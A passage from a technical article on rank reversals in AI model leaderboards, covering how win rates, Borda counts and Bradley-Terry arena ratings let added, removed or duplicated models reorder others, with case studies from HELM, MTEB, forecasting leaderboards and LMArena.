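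- *Benchmark weights*: The weight of a benchmark is the product of three factors, which measure how far apart its ten best recent models are, what share of recent models have taken it, and how new those models are. All three depend on the pool.

A benchmark has zero weight if fewer than three models from the past twelve months have results on it, so a new model can bring a benchmark into the ratings by being the third. Older models' existing results on that benchmark then start to count too. The new model could therefore reorder two others even if its own score doesn't fall between theirs on any benchmark.

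Hudson accepts this dependence because it lets the index drop benchmarks that no longer separate the best models. In a test of four weighting schemes, the rank correlation between any two was above 0.90. That suggests the broad order doesn't depend heavily on the choice of weights, but many neighbouring models could still swap places.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index instead builds on the S-curve method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, which estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Suppose model A has a result only on one benchmark and model B only on another. Their order then depends on which benchmark is harder, and adding a new model tested on both can change the difficulty estimates. If the new model does unexpectedly badly on A's benchmark, the estimated difficulty of that benchmark rises, and A can overtake B.

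This is a rank reversal by definition, but it is better justified than one caused by win rates because the new model adds relevant information. It can also change past rankings. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year after March 2023, but the length of that lead could change if a later fit moved GPT-4 or an early rival.

A leaderboard can keep its estimated question difficulties fixed when the pool changes. In June 2025, Stanford CRFM described a related method for HELM that estimates difficulties once and stores them. The researchers published difficulties estimated from 183 language models' results on more than 78,000 questions, and showed how to assess Llama 3.1 8B, which had played no part in the estimation. Adding a model this way does not change the other models' scores until someone re-estimates the difficulties.

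The main leaderboards compare as follows:

| Leaderboard | Basis of the order | Date | Can a new model reverse two others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic, HELM Lite | Mean win rate | December 2023 | Yes, until the pool froze in June 2026 |
| MTEB | Borda count | May 2026 | Yes |
| GIFT-Eval | Average rank | September 2026 | Yes |
| fev-bench | Win rate | 2025 | Yes |
| fev-bench | Skill score | 2025 | No |
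| Hudson's banking index | Standardised ratings, pool-based weights | July 2026 | Yes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Capabilities and difficulties estimated together | 2025 | Yes |
| HELM Capabilities, Long Context and Arabic | Mean score | March to December 2025 | No |

An index not in the table scores models against the current pool if its formula uses any number calculated from the listed models, such as a rank, a maximum, a standard deviation, an estimated difficulty or a benchmark weight. A plain average of raw scores with fixed weights uses no such number. New questions can also change the order of two models, even if the pool stays the same. Hudson notes that LiveBench, a benchmark designed to resist leaks into training data, gets new problems every month.

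### What happens to old scores?

Adding a model to a leaderboard based on win rates or Borda counts means recalculating the existing models' scores, even though nobody retests them. Hudson recomputes all ratings from scratch on each run and warns that they may shift as models and benchmarks are added. The published figures come from a fixed June 2026 snapshot, so another researcher with it could reproduce them.

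MTEB keeps records of everything that affects a raw score. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes version numbers for tasks, datasets, models and code. Each result is stored with the versions used to produce it, so anyone can run the same test again. Contributors submit results to a central repository, and the leaderboard reads them from there.

A reader can use these records to reproduce a model's raw score, but reproducing its Borda rank on a past date also requires the pool of models on the leaderboard that day. MTEB's results repository is versioned, so it should be possible to reconstruct an old pool, though this takes more work than looking up an old score. Without the pool, a statement such as "sixth on MTEB" is hard to check a year later.

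MTEB also gives separate names to different lists of tasks. The second English version has 41 tasks, down from 56 in the first, and the two versions' scores have a rank correlation of 0.90 among the models tested. The separate names prevent people from mistaking a change of tasks for a change in the models, but the pool of models has no version number.

HELM numbered its releases, and both HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities started at version 1.0.0. A mean win rate depends on which models are in the release, so readers need the release number to interpret it. GPT-4, for example, ranked first among the 31 models in HELM Lite 1.0.0.

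Filters can also change the order of the remaining models if they recalculate win rates or Borda counts, because each reader can then create a different pool. A filter that only hides rows leaves the order unchanged. MTEB at first showed by default only models that had not trained on any of its tasks or whose training data were unknown. Users objected that this hid strong models whose developers had been honest about their training data, and the maintainers replaced the rule with a more detailed display.

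### How a model can gain by leaving out a task

So far, every model has had a result on every task, but in practice some results are missing. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues) lists cost, limited computing power and private systems among the reasons. Each task then has its own pool, which contains only the models with a result on it.

As shown earlier, a model can raise its mean win rate by leaving out a weak task if the leaderboard averages only reported results. Let *w* be its mean win rate over *n* tasks and *p* its win rate on one of them. Leaving that task out changes its mean by

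(*w* − *p*)/(*n* − 1),

which is a gain whenever *p* is below *w*. Any model that is not equally good at everything has such a task.

In the HELM Long Context results, GPT-4.1 mini has a mean win rate of 0.65, but only 0.25 on multiple-choice questions about novels. Without that task, its mean would rise to 0.75, which would move it from fifth place to second.

Mean raw scores have a similar weakness, because they reward leaving out low-scoring tasks, even those the model is relatively good at. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 0.16 on summarising novels, but that was the fourth-best result of eleven. If its score on this task were left out, its mean score would rise from 0.530 to 0.622, and it would overtake GPT-4.1 for first place. Its mean win rate would fall slightly, to 0.64, because win rates take into account that the task is hard for all the models.

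A missing result can also affect the order of two other models, but only if the score depends on the pool. In the five-task example, B leads A after C joins, by 0.7 to 0.6 in mean win rate and by 7 to 6 in Borda points. Suppose C has results for only the first three tasks. B still leads by 0.7 to 0.6 in mean win rate, but A now leads by 6 to 5 in Borda points. On each of the last two tasks, B now beats one model instead of two, so it keeps its full win rate but earns one Borda point instead of two. When results are missing, mean win rate and the Borda count can therefore give opposite orders, and the choice of which results to report for C can decide whether A or B comes first.

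Adding up Borda points removes most of the incentive to skip tasks. A model that skips a task loses a point for every rival it would have beaten, while each rival that would have beaten it loses only one, so it gains on those rivals only if it would have finished last. But a model also loses points when its developer can't afford to run a test, which is unrelated to the model's quality.

### How leaderboards deal with the gaps

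Shchur and colleagues fill every gap in fev-bench with a score from a fixed model. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, it gets Seasonal Naive's score for that task. If its developer reports that it was trained on data from the task, it gets Chronos-Bolt's score. When the benchmark came out, Chronos-Bolt was the strongest of the models that had no reported training overlap with the benchmark and forecast each series only from its own past.

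They considered dropping the affected tasks instead. Dropping them for one model would mean comparing scores from different sets of tasks, and dropping them for everyone would shrink the benchmark with each such submission. When, as a check, they removed Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks with overlap for any other model, the order of the remaining models did not change.

Filling gaps this way keeps the table complete but counts some results twice. Moirai-2.0 had overlap on 28% of tasks, so its scores on those tasks are exact copies of Chronos-Bolt's. By the in-between rule, Chronos-Bolt's results there influence the order of the other models twice. The policy also discourages developers of strong models from training on the benchmark's data, but a model weaker than Chronos-Bolt on a task would gain by reporting overlap, since it would receive Chronos-Bolt's better score.

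Himmi and colleagues fill gaps with ranks instead of scores. Their method considers the complete orders that are compatible with the known results and then applies the Borda count. In the simplest case, where nothing else is known about the missing model, it is equally likely to hold any place on the task, so it is treated as average. This is fairer to a developer with a small budget than ranking the model last, but it rewards developers for skipping any task on which their model would have finished in the lower half.

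Hudson leaves missing scores blank, so a model's rating depends only on the benchmarks for which it has a score. Many of those scores come from the developers' own reports, which Hudson says may be selective. The rating accounts for opponents' strength, but it cannot correct for a developer who publishes only the scores that favor its model.

Hakari Bench, a leaderboard for text retrieval models, has the strictest rule for inclusion. As of August 2026, it ranks only models that have completed every task the reader selects, so selecting more tasks can shrink the pool. Hakari Bench averages each model's task scores, so losing a model does not change the order of the others. With win rates, losing a model could reorder the others even if they tied on the added tasks.

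## How often do reversals occur on multi-task leaderboards?

On four forecasting leaderboards, about one update in seven reversed the order of at least one pair of top-ten entries that nobody had rerun. This is the best available estimate of how often reversals happen in practice, and there seems to be no comparable count for language models. Earlier studies proved that reversals can occur on well-known benchmarks, but they mostly looked for possible cases, so their results are little help in estimating how often reversals happen.

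### The top two models on HELM

In 2023, *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* examined a version of HELM that ranked 37 models by mean win rate over 16 scenarios. The top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the list included Cohere Medium, a smaller and weaker model also made by Cohere.

This fits the pattern described earlier, in which a weaker relative helps a model by ranking just below it.

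The swap also means the two leaders were close. In a complete table, each of the 37 models has 16 × 36 = 576 comparisons, and adding one model can change the lead between two others by at most 16 wins. The lead must therefore have been under 16 wins, or less than 3 percentage points of win rate, both with and without Cohere Medium.

The researchers also simulated other choices of scenarios by drawing repeatedly from HELM's own 16. They concluded that, with a lead that small, a different choice would quite likely have produced a different winner, and they called it pointless to discuss which model was best.

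Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also demonstrated reversals by choosing which classifiers to include. Their swap of ResNet for STSF, described earlier, had the second effect of making the difference between DrCIF and InceptionTime statistically significant. The test uses only the two classifiers' own results, but the usual correction for multiple comparisons depends on all the other pairs in the study. Adding or removing a model can therefore change whether the difference between two others is judged significant, as well as their order.

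These are single cases that researchers found or constructed. They don't indicate how many other additions would have left the order alone.

### A search for the worst case

Zhang and Hardt measured how much adding models can reorder the others on eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate: one for code, three from HELM and seven from HEIM, a related benchmark for image generators. On each, they first ranked only the top 20% of models against one another. They then used an optimisation algorithm to search the other 80% for a group of models whose addition would change that order as much as possible.

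They used two measures of disturbance. One is the share of pairs that end up in the opposite order. The other is the largest move by any single model, divided by the largest move possible:

maximum rank change = (most places moved by any model)/(number of top models − 1).

This second measure reached at least 0.5 on more than half of the benchmarks, but a value of 0.5 can mean a small move. On the HEIM benchmarks, which have only 26 models each, the top 20% is about five models, so it means a move of two places. On the HELM benchmarks, which have 67 models, it would mean six places out of a possible twelve. On one HEIM benchmark for image aesthetics, the share of reversed pairs reached 0.4, or four pairs out of ten.

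A worst-case search cannot show how often reversals occur. The 21 models left over on a HEIM benchmark can form about two million groups to add, and those left over on HELM can form about 18 quadrillion. The algorithm looks for the most disruptive group, whereas a real leaderboard goes through only one sequence of additions. The starting point is also artificial, since HELM never published a ranking of its top 13 models alone. But the algorithm only approximates the worst case, so an even more disruptive group may exist.

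*Leaderboard Hacking* took a similar approach to leaderboards based on people's votes. For each model, it looked for the model family that most affected that model's rank, and found maximum shifts of one to four places.

By contrast, a test in *RankLLM* (2026) found little reordering. The paper's ranking method gives more weight to difficult questions, and it estimates difficulty from the results of the models on the list. The researchers expanded the pool from 30 models to 50 by adding two copies of each of the ten weakest. The top 20 kept their places, and none of the bottom ten moved by more than two. This is reassuring about adding many weak models, but even under mean win rate, a newcomer cannot reverse the order of two models that both beat it on every task.

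### Do benchmarks with more varied tasks have more reversals?

Zhang and Hardt argue that a benchmark can be diverse or stable, but not both. They measure diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. For *m* models and *n* tasks, they add up each model's ranks and let *D* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

diversity = 1 − 12*D*/(*n*²(*m*³ − *m*)).

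With three models and two tasks, identical orders give rank totals of 2, 4 and 6, so *D* is 8 and diversity is 0. Opposite orders give every model a total of 4, so *D* is 0 and diversity is 1.

Across the benchmarks, diversity correlated at 0.61 with the share of reversed pairs and at 0.50 with the maximum rank change. This is modest evidence, because there are only eleven real benchmarks and calculating diversity required estimating missing scores. But there is also a theoretical reason to expect a link, since reversals can occur only if tasks rank the models differently. How many occur also depends on how close the models are and which models are added.

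Their nine-task example, introduced earlier to explain the mechanism, has this kind of disagreement:

| Tasks | Order before S joins | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 5 to 7 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 8 and 9 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S joins, P and Q have ten wins each. Afterwards Q leads P by 19 wins to 16, although the order of the first three models on each task has not changed.

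### One added model in 57 subjects

*Beyond Arrow* reports a figure closer to a frequency, using HELM's results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. For each subject, the researchers ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, running time and output length. Then they added one more model and ranked all 16 again. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original 15 models changed order.

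In high school world history, the added model was Llama 2 13B:

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5 72B |
| 4 | Qwen1.5 72B | GPT-3.5 |
| 5 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |

Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, so it didn't change their accuracy ranks. But it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on running time without affecting GPT-3.5. With only three metrics, moving one place on one metric changes a model's average rank by a third of a place, which can easily reverse the order of two models with close averages.

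The appendix doesn't explain how the researchers chose the added model, or whether they tried several for each subject. HELM's MMLU data include 22 models with complete results, which leaves seven that could be added to the first 15. If the researchers tried all seven and counted a subject whenever any of them caused a flip, 44 out of 57 subjects would imply only about a 19% chance of a flip per added model, assuming the flips are independent.

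A subject is also counted if any of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changes order, so the count could reach 44 of 57 subjects even if very few pairs changed order. The metrics in this test often conflict, since accurate models are often slow. Rankings that combine only measures of accuracy should have fewer reversals.

### What happened when real models arrived

In November 2026, Sikder and Pillutla measured how often reversals occur by replaying the published histories of four forecasting leaderboards. At each update, they counted the pairs that reversed among entries that had been in the top ten and whose own files hadn't changed. They also skipped updates that changed the evaluation tasks, so any reversal they counted must have come from other entries.

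| Leaderboard | Updates | Updates with a reversal | Share | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 141 | 14 | 10% | 20 |
| TIME | 44 | 12 | 27% | 13 |
| fev-bench | 30 | 2 | 7% | 2 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 11 | 3 | 27% | 8 |
| All four | 226 | 31 | 14% | 43 |

Reversals are fairly common on a leaderboard as a whole, but a top ten contains 45 pairs, so a typical pair had only about a 0.4% chance of reversing in a given update.

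At most 26 of the 43 reversals changed the order that a leaderboard displayed by default. TIME sorts its main table by average error, and its 13 reversals happened in a secondary column of average ranks. On GIFT-Eval, four of the 20 reversals happened before August 5, 2025, while the leaderboard still ranked entries by a different measure of error.

The number of reversals also depends on how doubtful results are treated. On Chronos Benchmark II, 74 results came from models trained on the test data. When Sikder and Pillutla replaced them with Chronos-Bolt's results, the number of reversed pairs fell from eight to four.

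They also tested hypothetical changes to the current leaderboards, which gives a direct comparison between deliberately disruptive additions and ordinary ones:

| Change | GIFT-Eval: top ten reordered | fev-bench: top ten reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a near-copy of a listed entry | 42 of 128 cases (33%) | 8 of 40 cases (20%) |
| Removing one entry from outside the top ten | 28 of 121 cases (23%) | 2 of 30 cases (7%) |
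| A real update | 14 of 141 updates (10%) | 2 of 30 updates (7%) |

Reversals seem to be becoming more frequent on GIFT-Eval. In the ten weeks after the main analysis, the leaderboard had 38 more updates, and eight of them (21%) reversed a pair in the top ten. It had grown from 128 displayed entries to 170, and the median gap between neighbours in the top ten had shrunk from 0.91 places to 0.48, making reversals easier. However, seven of the eight reversals involved the same two entries, limix_moe and EXAONE-Forecast-Agent, which kept swapping places as others were added.

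Shchur and colleagues proved that GIFT-Eval's average ranks and fev-bench's win rates are equivalent. However, the rates of reversal may not carry over to language models, because HELM and MTEB have different tasks, gaps between models and mixtures of model families. Replaying MTEB's versioned results in the same way could show whether the rates carry over.

### Which entries changed places?

None of GIFT-Eval's 20 reversals involved first or second place. The highest-ranked were between third and fourth, and 16 of the 20 were between adjacent models. Of the 14 updates that caused reversals, 11 did so through a single new entry.

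One of the exceptions was the addition of the Toto-2.0 family, in five sizes, on April 30, 2026, when Migas-1.0 fell behind both Synapse and ZooCast-Top1. This changed the order of models outside the family, whereas on HELM the smaller Cohere model affected the place of the larger one. Five similar models are likely to rank close together on each task, so their effects on other pairs can add up.

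Part of this change lasted less than a day. Another model, Granite-FlowState-r1.1, also arrived on April 30, and Migas-1.0 moved back ahead of ZooCast-Top1. RacineCast-1 and RacineCast-1-NC, two versions of one developer's system, swapped places on July 31 and swapped back a week later. The number of reversals therefore overstates the number of lasting changes to the order.

The two reversals on fev-bench were also between very close neighbours. In October 2026, ChakraTS was second with a win rate of 85.39%, 0.13 points ahead of TimesFM-3 at 85.26%. A day later, after timeh2o-v1-tiny was added, TimesFM-3 was second with 84.91%, 0.25 points ahead of ChakraTS at 84.66%.

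### How large are reversals compared with sampling error?

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of everything a model might have to do, so a different but equally reasonable set of tasks could produce a different order. Sikder and Pillutla calculated what they call each leaderboard's *resolution*, the smallest true difference that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect 80% of the time. For GIFT-Eval, the resolution is about three times the standard error of the difference between two entries.

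How well a leaderboard can tell models apart depends more on the number of independent datasets than on the number of tasks. GIFT-Eval has 97 test configurations, but they come from 28 datasets, and results on the same dataset tend to be correlated. Neighbouring models in its top ten differ by a median of 0.91 places in average rank, while the smallest difference it can detect between them has a median of 6.8 places. GIFT-Eval would need about 48 times as many datasets to detect gaps as small as the actual ones.

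The three entries whose order reversed completely in September 2026 were even closer. After the reversal, Falcon-Agent led CastStar by 0.07 places and CastStar led limix_moe by 0.01, while the resolutions for those two pairs were 6.8 and 4.2 places. The data did not establish which of the three was best, either before or after the reversal.

This is expected from the in-between rule, under which a single newcomer can overturn a lead in average rank only if the lead is smaller than one place. The smallest lead that GIFT-Eval could reliably detect between neighbouring models in its top ten was 1.74 places, so a single newcomer could not have overturned any reliably detectable lead between them.

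For someone choosing between two models, most of the observed reversals therefore shouldn't matter much, because neither order was reliable. They matter more to a developer who advertises second place, or to a reader who takes a swap to mean that one model has improved. The effects of several new entries can also add up and overturn a larger lead. The 42 entries that GIFT-Eval gained in the autumn of 2026 could in theory have shifted the gap between two older entries by almost 42 places, far more than the leaderboard's resolution.

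Better data would reduce sampling error without removing the dependence on the pool. BOOM, another forecasting benchmark, has 2,554 series. If each counts as an independent source, its resolution is about 0.2 places, and the test can distinguish all nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten. But the median gap between neighbours is only 0.31 places, so one suitably placed new model could still reverse a difference that the data had established. Sikder and Pillutla did not replay BOOM's history, so it is unclear whether this has happened.

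## Do ratings built from pairwise votes avoid the problem?

Ratings built from pairwise votes avoid the problem only under ideal conditions. Arenas, which are leaderboards built from people's votes between pairs of answers, usually rate models with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor one strength, estimated from wins and losses. If one strength per model explains the votes, and there are enough votes, adding a model doesn't change the order of the others. But one strength per model explains real preferences only roughly. In a set of about 100,000 votes from the best-known arena, 42% of models ranked at least one place higher because of a single other model.

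### From votes to strengths

On an arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The best-known arena launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. It has no fixed set of tasks, and some pairs of models are compared far more often than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of Chatbot Arena, explains that a plain win rate would be unfair here because it counts all wins equally, so a model that happened to face weak opponents would look strong.

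The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each model a positive strength π and assumes that

probability that A beats B = π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)).

Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A then beats B in 4/6 = 67% of votes, B beats C in 2/3 = 67%, and A beats C in 4/5 = 80%. If A and C had never met, the first two results would be enough to predict the third. With 30 votes per pair, the expected results are as follows:

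| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| B | 10 | – | 20 | 30 |
| C | 6 | 10 | – | 16 |

An arena uses such counts to find the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Only the ratios between strengths affect the fit, so strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. The published rating is the logarithm of the strength, rescaled to resemble a chess rating, so doubling a model's strength adds about 120 points.

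### When a newcomer leaves the order alone

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true, votes are unlimited, and model D joins with a strength of 8. The results among A, B and C stay the same, and D beats A in 8/12 = 67% of votes, B in 80% and C in 89%. Strengths of 8 for D, 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C reproduce all of these results, so the best fit keeps the old ratios between A, B and C. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a newcomer's effect on the others' estimated strengths shrinks to zero as the number of votes per pair grows.

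The published ratings can still change. If the leaderboard fixes the average rating at 1,000, then A, B and C start at about 1,120, 1,000 and 880. When D enters at 1,181, the others fall to 1,060, 940 and 819. All three lose about 60 points, so the gaps between them stay the same.

A shift in ratings is therefore weak evidence of a change in order. In the debate benchmark mentioned earlier, adding one model raised DeepSeek V3's rating by 18 points. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* treats this rise as a reason to prefer TrueSkill, another rating method, because the same kind of addition moved DeepSeek V3's TrueSkill rating only from 492.0 to 489.4. But the two methods use different scales, so the smaller change does not prove that TrueSkill keeps the order more stable.

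### When one strength per model is not enough

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, discuss the use of the Bradley-Terry model in training language models on human preferences. They give an example in which five people rank colours, and green then joins red and blue:

| | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Before green joins | Red, blue | Blue, red |
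| After green joins | Red, green, blue | Blue, red, green |

At first, blue beats red by three votes to two. If everyone then votes once on every pair, red beats green 5–0, but blue beats green only 3–2. Red now has 7 wins in total, blue has 6 and green has 2.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these 15 votes gives strengths of about 4.7 for red, 3.5 for blue and 1 for green. Red ranks first, and the model predicts it would beat blue 58% of the time, although blue won 60% of the votes between them. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results, because if blue were stronger than red, it would also do better than red against green, but it did worse.

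More votes would not help, because a million people divided in the same proportions would produce the same strengths. The in-between rule explains the reversal. Two people rank green between the other two with red on top, and nobody ranks it between them with blue on top, so red's lead over blue rises by two wins, from −1 to 1.

Two groups of arena users with different tastes, or two kinds of prompt, could have the same effect. *Leaderboard Hacking* reports that models' win rates vary widely between subsets of prompts, such as those in different languages. A single strength score per model cannot fully describe votes that vary in this way.

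### The link with the Borda count

Red also has the highest Borda count. This is expected because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2024 that Bradley-Terry ratings and the Borda count give the same order if every pair meets equally often.

The proof, which Hays and colleagues also give, starts from the fact that each model's predicted and actual total wins are equal at the best fit. If A is stronger than B, the formula gives A a better chance than B against every third model, and a better than even chance against B. When all pairs have the same number of votes, A therefore has more predicted wins than B, and so more actual wins. This means that ranking the models by strength gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

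When every pair of models gets the same number of votes, adding a newcomer moves model B ahead of model A if B's wins against the newcomer exceed A's by more than A's existing lead in total wins. This cannot happen if the Bradley-Terry model is true and votes are unlimited, because the stronger of the two then does better against every opponent.

Real arenas do not pair models equally often, so the link is only approximate. Suppose red and blue meet ten times as often as before, with blue winning by 30 votes to 20, while the votes involving green stay the same. The best fit now keeps blue ahead and predicts that it would beat red 58% of the time. The arena's choice of pairs can therefore determine whether a newcomer causes a reversal. LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. This probably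 gives those models more influence over the order of the others.

### Telling a reversal from noise

On a benchmark, deleting one model's row leaves the other models' raw scores untouched. On an arena, deleting a model also deletes every vote for or against it, and those votes helped to estimate the strength of its opponents. The order of two opponents can then change for either of two reasons:

- *Misfit*: one strength per model doesn't describe people's preferences, as in the colour example. This kind of reversal can persist however many votes there are.
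- *Noise*: one of the two was lucky in its votes against the deleted model. This kind becomes rarer as votes accumulate.

On a live arena, people keep voting on matchups between the earlier models after a newcomer joins. A change in order caused by those votes is not rank reversal. To isolate the newcomer's effect, an analyst has to fit ratings to the same set of votes twice, once with the newcomer's votes and once without them. Refitting after deleting as many votes at random as the newcomer had shows roughly how much change to expect from noise alone.

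*Leaderboard Hacking* made both comparisons, using about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. It first removed whole families of models, the test mentioned earlier in which the most influential family moved a model by one to four places. It compared each remaining model's place with and without the family's votes, leaving the family's own members out of both rankings. Claude models most often had the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them had taken part in 14,000 votes, more than any other model. Some models also ranked higher because of others in their own family. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, gained two places from the presence of other Claude models.

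Random deletions explained some of these shifts, but not the gains that other models owed to the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families.

The researchers found that 42% of models rose at least one place because of a single other model, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone raised six models by one to three places. For 38% of models, adding or removing one other model produced a larger gain than deleting the same number of votes at random.

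That comparison suggests, but does not prove, that noise is not the whole explanation. The researchers made only five random deletions for each removed model and looked for the most helpful of dozens of candidates, so some candidates could have beaten the random deletions by luck. The 42% is the share of models that at least one other model helps, not the chance that a typical new model changes the order.

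Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the most influential model in several sets of votes. In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, removing that model moved 28 others, one of them by ten places, although it had taken part in only 6.2% of the votes. In MT-Bench, a set of 3,355 expert judgements, removing the most influential model did not move any of the others, even though it had taken part in 30.3% of the comparisons. The share of votes a model takes part in is therefore a poor guide to its influence across different arenas.

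These results don't separate misfit from noise, because the researchers didn't compare them with random deletions of the same size. In another test on the same Chatbot Arena data, deleting two carefully chosen votes changed which model held 22nd place. It took 19 deletions to reverse the order so that the two models' confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty of each rating, did not overlap.

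LMArena's main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so noise should matter less there than in these smaller sets, but more votes would not remove reversals caused by misfit.

### A reweighted rating

Anyone allowed to submit models could exploit this dependence by adding ones that help a favourite. *Leaderboard Hacking* raised one model by 15 places by adding ten copies of the model that helped it most.

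The proposed defence borrows from a variant of the Borda count that Nauru uses in its elections. A candidate receives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, instead of one point for each rival ranked lower. Differences near the bottom of a ballot then count for little, so adding candidates there has less effect.

For arenas, the researchers first rank models by how many others they beat head to head. They then multiply the wins of the model in place *r* by

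weight = (1 − β) + β/*r*,

and fit the Bradley-Terry model to the reweighted wins. The parameter β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0.75, a win by the tenth-placed model counts 0.325 times as much as a win by the first. The last column below converts the published rank correlations into shares of pairs:

| β | Largest gain from added copies, in places | Average of each model's largest gain | Pairs in a different order from the standard rating |
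|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard rating) | 15 | 2.74 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 7.4% |

The researchers prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. This setting also reverses the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models before anyone adds a copy. β = 0.5 looks like a reasonable alternative, since it lowers both the largest and the average gain and changes the original order less.

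No setting makes the order independent of which models are in the pool. A model's weight depends on its rank among the others, so adding a strong model can lower the weights of the models below it.

### Why identical copies can help their producer

Copies can be useful even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Hays and colleagues assume that it is, and that a producer wants to have the top model on one or more leaderboards. They identify two effects of submitting a copy:

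- The *lottery ticket effect*: each copy collects its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score. The producer benefits from whichever copy does best.
- The *new competitor effect*: the copy adds votes against every other model, which can slightly raise or lower the producer's chances.

The first effect always helps. Suppose ten producers each submit one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits *k* copies in total, its chance becomes *k*/(*k* + 9), or 36% with five copies. Hays and colleagues prove that the first effect outweighs the second if there are enough models and votes, the copied model has a realistic chance of winning, and the producer is not already certain to win.

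This differs from a rank reversal because the producer's best place can improve even if the copies leave the order of the other models unchanged. The advantage comes from the limited number of votes, since with unlimited votes all copies would receive the same rating.

To estimate the advantage, Hays and colleagues simulated votes using Arena's published ratings from January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths. One extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards, such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models with ratings close to many others gained most, because a few rating points gained by chance could move them up several places.

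A small experiment on the real arena had a similar result. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was within the expected noise. The difference was probably noise, but it still put the copies several places apart in a list sorted by estimated rating.

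Hays and colleagues propose that producers rank their own models in advance. The arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score of any model that its producer ranked above it. A second copy could no longer beat the first, so the producer would have to choose which copy to rely on before seeing the scores. In the simulations, this removed nearly all the advantage, although a few models still gained up to about two places from the new competitor effect. The main disadvantage is that an unlucky score for one model can lower the scores of better-scoring models from the same producer.

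### The dispute over retired models

Arenas also remove models from voting, and in 2025 this became part of a public dispute about Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues examined 243 public models and found that the organisers had almost stopped including 205 of them in votes, while officially listing only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models, 87.8% of the open-weight models and 89% of the fully open-source ones. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted models itself.

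They were concerned about both fairness and the ratings. A retired model's old votes stay in the data, but it gets no new ones. This does harm mainly because the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts, for instance, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model's rating reflects an outdated mix of prompts, and its old results still affect the ratings of its former opponents.

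Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 votes on four models, A to D, with one kind of task dominating the first half and another the second. Model B beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When they removed D halfway through, B and C ranked higher than they did when D stayed, and A ranked lower. In a second simulation, they restricted which models could be compared, and the ratings misplaced four of seven models. In the extreme case, where no votes compare models across two groups, the Bradley-Terry model cannot determine how the groups compare.

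LMArena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones. It denied favouring large companies and said the paper undercounted open models, giving their share as 8.8% when it was 40.9%. Much of the disagreement over this share comes from definitions. The paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight ones, which together come close to LMArena's figure. LMArena did not include the count of 205 retired models in its list of factual objections.

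The critics have the stronger case on transparency, since LMArena agreed to change its practice. Their case that retirements distorted the ranking is weaker, because it rests on simulations with win rates and pairings they chose. They did not show that the real arena had split into unconnected groups, or measure how many models had changed places. Refitting the old votes could not fully determine how many had, because the retired models never received the votes needed for that comparison.

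## Which scoring rules prevent reversals, and what do they give up?

A leaderboard can prevent reversals by averaging raw scores, rescaling them between fixed anchors, comparing every model with a frozen pool, or averaging ratios to a reference model. But each of these rules gives some tasks more weight than others, and that weighting can decide the order. Pairwise majority gives every task the same weight, but it does not always produce a ranking. Preventing reversals can also make a leaderboard easier to game. On two benchmarks, a developer could reach the top by training on far fewer tasks under the mean score than under mean win rate.

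### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Zhang and Hardt adapted Arrow's impossibility theorem to benchmarks that use only the order of the models on each task. No such benchmark can meet all four of these conditions:

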